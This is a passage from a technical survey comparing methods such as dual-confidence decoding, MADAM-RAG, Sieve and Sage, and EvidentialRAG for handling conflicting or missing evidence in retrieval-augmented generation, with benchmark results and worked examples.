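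Later methods adjust $a$ as the model writes. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes one, AdaCAD, which sets $a$ at each token from the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the passages. The divergence measures how much the passages and the model's memory disagree, but it doesn't indicate which is right.

### Contrasting one passage with another

Context-aware decoding treats all the retrieved passages as one block, so it can't favour a good passage over a bad one. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compare the passages with each other instead:

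1. Before writing, the model answers yes or no to whether each passage contains enough information for the question. The probability of "yes", as a share of "yes" and "no" together, is the passage's sufficiency score $q_i$.
2. At every token, the system runs the model with all the passages together, and with each passage alone. The token confidence $c_i$ is high when passage $i$ alone makes one token stand out from the rest.
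3. The system adds the two scores and finds the passage with the highest total, $s^+$, and the one with the lowest, $s^-$.
4. It adjusts the logits from the full set of passages by the difference between these two:

$$\ell_{\text{new}} = \ell_{\text{all}} + \min(1,\, s^+ - s^-)\,(\ell^+ - \ell^-)$$

Suppose Passage C, the newspaper report about Alder Street, has a total of 0.9, and Passage B, about Alder Road, has 0.3. The difference is 0.6. With invented logits, the rule then works like this:

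| Token | All passages | Passage C alone | Passage B alone | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "September" | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 3.3 |
| "June" | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 − 0.6 × 2.5 = 0.5 |

The model now chooses a month supported by a passage about the right library, instead of the wrong library's month. But this depends on the model giving Passage B the lower score, and models often fail to notice such mismatches.

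To test the method, Li and colleagues built a benchmark called DRQA from 568 invented facts about companies, which no model could know from training. One question asks for a grocery chain's food waste reduction rate in the second quarter of 2024. Each question comes with one correct document. The others give a false value, give an older value or don't answer the question. A judge model, which the researchers hadn't checked against human labels, scored the answers:

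| Model | Documents | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware | Dual-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 5 | 11.4% | 10.9% | 16.7% |
| | 10 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5 | 17.8% | 17.8% | 21.5% |
| | 10 | 10.6% | 10.2% | 13.0% |
| Phi-3 14B | 5 | 15.0% | 15.5% | 20.3% |
| | 10 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 12.3% |

Dual-confidence decoding scored highest in every row, but even its best result got about four in five questions wrong. Across DRQA and four standard question sets, it had the top score in 28 of 30 comparisons, though its gains on the standard sets were often below one point.

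Standard context-aware decoding scored within 0.8 points of ordinary decoding in all 30 comparisons. The difference may be small because these newer models already follow the passages closely, which leaves less for the rule to correct.

Most of the benefit of dual-confidence decoding came from the yes-or-no question about sufficiency. Without it, Qwen3.5 2B's score with five documents fell by 6.3 points, more than the 5.3 points the full method had gained over ordinary decoding. Removing the token confidence changed the score by only 0.2 points. But a document with a false value also contains enough information to answer. Li and colleagues had added phrases such as "last I heard" to the false documents, and the model may have been responding partly to those phrases. A false document written confidently could be harder to reject.

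The method also returns one answer without telling the user about the others. If a newspaper and a newsletter give different months and both seem sufficient, a tiny difference in their scores can decide which month the method returns.

The system needs six predictions per token with five documents and eleven with ten, instead of the usual one. A version that uses only the sufficiency score needs three predictions per token for any number of documents, and it did about as well in the test on Qwen3.5 2B. All these decoding rules need the model's logits at each step, so developers who receive only finished text can't use them.

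### Deciding whether to give the answer

In selective generation, the model writes its answer as usual, and the system then decides whether to show it to the user. Joren and colleagues base that decision on two signals. A rater model with 24 billion parameters labels the context as sufficient or not, and the answering model estimates the probability that its own answer is right.

In one method, researchers estimate the chance that a model's answer is correct. For models that are cheap to run, they sample 20 answers and ask the model five times whether the answer is correct. For commercial models, they ask for the two most likely answers with a probability for each, and keep the likelier one.

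A logistic regression then combines the two signals. With $s$ as 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise, and $c$ as the model's confidence, the estimated chance that the answer is right has the form

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0 + w_1 s + w_2 c)}}$$

The weights come from examples with known answers. Suppose, for illustration, that they are −2, 1 and 3. If the model is 60% confident, the score is 69% with sufficient context and 45% without it. With a cutoff of 50%, the system answers only in the first case. If the model is 90% confident, the score is 67% even with insufficient context, so the system answers.

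A developer can change the cutoff without retraining the model. A medical system might use a high cutoff and a trivia assistant a low one.

Adding the sufficiency label raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with using the model's confidence alone. The largest gain, over 10%, was for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA, when the system answered only the questions with the highest confidence scores. The label made no difference for the same model on Musique, where the regression gave it a weight of zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, so its confidence probably already predicted most of the errors.

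This method aims for correct answers, whether or not the passages support them, so it deliberately allows a confident answer from memory when the passages don't contain it. It also has the weakness that Setiawan found in instructions, because a false passage can contain enough information to answer the question and make the model confident. In both cases, the answer looks ordinary to the user.

### One agent for each passage

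Some questions should get several answers, and a system that looks for a single best answer will miss the others. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) present RAMDocs, a dataset that mixes such questions with false and irrelevant documents. In their main example, a user asks when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for the professor, and a third falsely gives 1998. A good answer includes the first two years and leaves out the third.

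RAMDocs has 500 questions about names that several people or things share. Each question has one to three valid answers, each supported by one to three documents. It also has up to two documents with a false answer and up to two irrelevant or low-quality ones. The average question has 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a valid answer. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

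Their method, MADAM-RAG, gives each document to a separate agent. The agents are copies of the same language model:

1. Each agent answers the question from its own document, without seeing the others.
2. Another call to the model, the aggregator, reads all the agents' answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. Each agent reads the combined answer and explanation, and then keeps or revises its own answer.
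4. The aggregator writes a new combined answer. The process stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

Reading the documents separately prevents three documents about the basketball player from outweighing one about the professor. The aggregator's comparison in step 2 may then show that 1963 and 1956 belong to different people, while 1998 contradicts another document about the same person.

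The researchers compared MADAM-RAG with Astute RAG and with an ordinary prompt containing all the documents. They also used AmbigDocs, where every document is about a valid answer, and a part of FaithEval in which some documents contain false information but only one answer is correct:

| Model | Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary prompt | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
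| | Astute RAG | 37.1% | 46.8% | 31.8% |
| | MADAM-RAG | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Ordinary prompt | 38.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| | Astute RAG | 44.6% | 39.8% | 20.8% |
| | MADAM-RAG | 57.7% | 52.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary prompt | 21.0% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| | Astute RAG | 34.0% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| | MADAM-RAG | 38.5% | 63.0% | 28.0% |

MADAM-RAG scored highest throughout, with substantial gains on the two simpler tests. On RAMDocs, it scored 34.4%, compared with a best score of 32.6% without it. That difference is nine questions out of 500 and could easily be chance. Astute RAG raised scores on FaithEval but lowered them on AmbigDocs, probably because it picks one group of documents as the most reliable even when several answers are valid.

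The method takes many more model calls than an ordinary prompt, which needs only one. Each round uses one call per document and one for the aggregator, so an average RAMDocs question takes about 6.5 calls per round and up to 20 in all. Each agent's prompt is shorter, though, because it contains only one document. The later rounds added 5.3 points on FaithEval with Llama. On RAMDocs, they raised the share of the model's answers that were correct only from 67.4% to 68.6%, so a developer might reasonably stop after the first round for similar questions.

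When Wang and colleagues increased the number of false documents from one to three, with one document for each correct answer, MADAM-RAG's accuracy still fell, as did that of the other methods, although it stayed above theirs. Separate agents may also have trouble when no single document contains the answer, a case RAMDocs doesn't test. For example, an agent that reads only that Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite* can't determine when the director was born, so the aggregator has to connect the two facts from the agents' replies.

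### Filtering and routing before the answer

Checking the passages for conflicts before the large model writes anything takes less compute. *Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) does this with a small classifier that has about one fifty-fourth as many parameters as the generator. The classifier takes the question and all the passages together and estimates the probability that misleading passages are mixed in with good ones. If the probability is 50% or more, the system declines to answer without calling the generator. Otherwise the generator, either Llama 3 8B or a specialist model of the same size, answers or declines for lack of evidence.

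On 491 medical questions, this system gave 140 wrong answers, compared with 319 for a single model trained to withhold answers. It answered fewer of the answerable questions (86.2% instead of 91.4%) and was right on a smaller share of those it answered (46.0% instead of 50.9%). The improvement therefore came from withholding at better times, not from better answers. Skipping the generator also made the system up to twice as fast as the single model.

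Because withholding leaves every question with conflicting passages unanswered, Won and colleagues also tried removing the misleading passage. They left out each of the five passages in turn, ran the classifier on the remaining four, and sent the filtered set to the generator. On 113 flagged questions based on Google results, accuracy was 86.7% with this filtering and 24.7% without it.

That gain may not carry over to real disagreements. If the newspaper and the newsletter are the only relevant passages, removing either one resolves the contradiction, and the classifier has no obvious basis for choosing between the two months. Won and colleagues created their misleading passages by altering a correct sentence and expanding it into a full document. The gain may have come from the classifier learning to detect signs of that process, or from other passages that supported the correct answer.

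Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, route conflicts to a different kind of answer. A small model reads each passage and divides a total of 1 between the possible answers and "uncertain". An irrelevant passage puts almost everything on "uncertain". For two passages, let $h$ be the product of their uncertain shares, and $K$ the sum of the products of their support for different answers. The combined uncertainty is

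$$U = h + 0.6K$$

The system answers directly if $U$ is below 0.35, reports the disagreement if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and withholds an answer if it is higher. Suppose Passage C gives 0.8 to September, Passage D gives 0.8 to November, and each leaves 0.2 uncertain. Then $h$ is 0.04, $K$ is 0.64 and $U$ is about 0.42, so the system should tell the user about both months. Two irrelevant passages would have a $U$ near 1, and the system would withhold an answer. This separates the two situations that Setiawan's prompts treat alike when the conflict is visible in the passages, but a lone false passage still looks like good evidence.

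The researchers tested this on a set of questions with unreliable or contradictory passages, using Llama 3 70B as the generator. They compared it with Corrective RAG, which checks the quality of retrieval and tries to repair it:

| Outcome | Ordinary RAG | Corrective RAG | EvidentialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response contains an unsupported or contradicted claim | 68.4% | 45.3% | 34.8% |
| Response explains the disagreement properly | 12.1% | 35.2% | 51.2% |
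| System withholds | 5.2% | 25.1% | 39.2% |

The share of disagreements that the system explained is the most useful result, because reporting a conflict helps the user more than refusing to answer. Extra caution could account for much of the 10.5-point drop in unsupported claims, since withholding rose by 14.1 points, although a separate score for factual accuracy also improved. Hossain and colleagues adjusted EvidentialRAG's figures in the first two rows to match human labels, but apparently not the other systems' figures. The method adds one pass by an 8-billion-parameter model, which can process all the passages at once.

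### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on which defect is most common in the passages a system retrieves. A company whose documents often lack the answer might need only a prompt instruction and an output field that records the decision to withhold an answer. A company whose documents include several versions of the same policy would gain more from a system that reports conflicts. The drawbacks described below come from different models and tests, so they show what kind of drawback to expect but can't be used to rank the remedies.

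| Remedy | Defect it addresses | Defect it leaves or worsens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to withhold | Missing evidence | A false passage that seems sufficient | Answers from supportive passages fell from 91.7% to 79.3% |
| Comparison with memory | A false passage that contradicts a correct memory | A correct passage that contradicts a wrong memory | A second call, and 49.8% of answerable questions withheld |
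| Context-aware decoding | Memory that overrides a correct passage | False passages and near misses, which it can amplify | Two predictions per token |
| Dual-confidence decoding | Weak or irrelevant passages among good ones | Convincing false passages, and conflicts the user should hear about | One prediction per passage for each token, plus one |
| Selective generation | Insufficient context when confidence is low | Confident answers from memory or from false passages | A rater model, up to 25 extra calls, and withholding that depends on the cutoff |
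| MADAM-RAG | Several valid answers mixed with false ones | Repeated false claims, and perhaps facts split between passages | Up to about 20 calls |
| Sieve and Sage | Visible conflicts and missing evidence | Conflicts the user should hear about | A small classifier, and 5 points fewer answerable medical questions answered |
| EvidentialRAG | Visible conflicts and missing evidence | A lone false passage | A pass by a smaller model, and withholding up from 25.1% to 39.2% |
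| Masking attention heads | Irrelevant text | Good passages mixed with irrelevant ones, which the model may use less well | Access to the model's weights |
| Training to withhold | Missing evidence | Partial evidence, unless the training includes it | Training, and up to 23.4% of answerable questions withheld |
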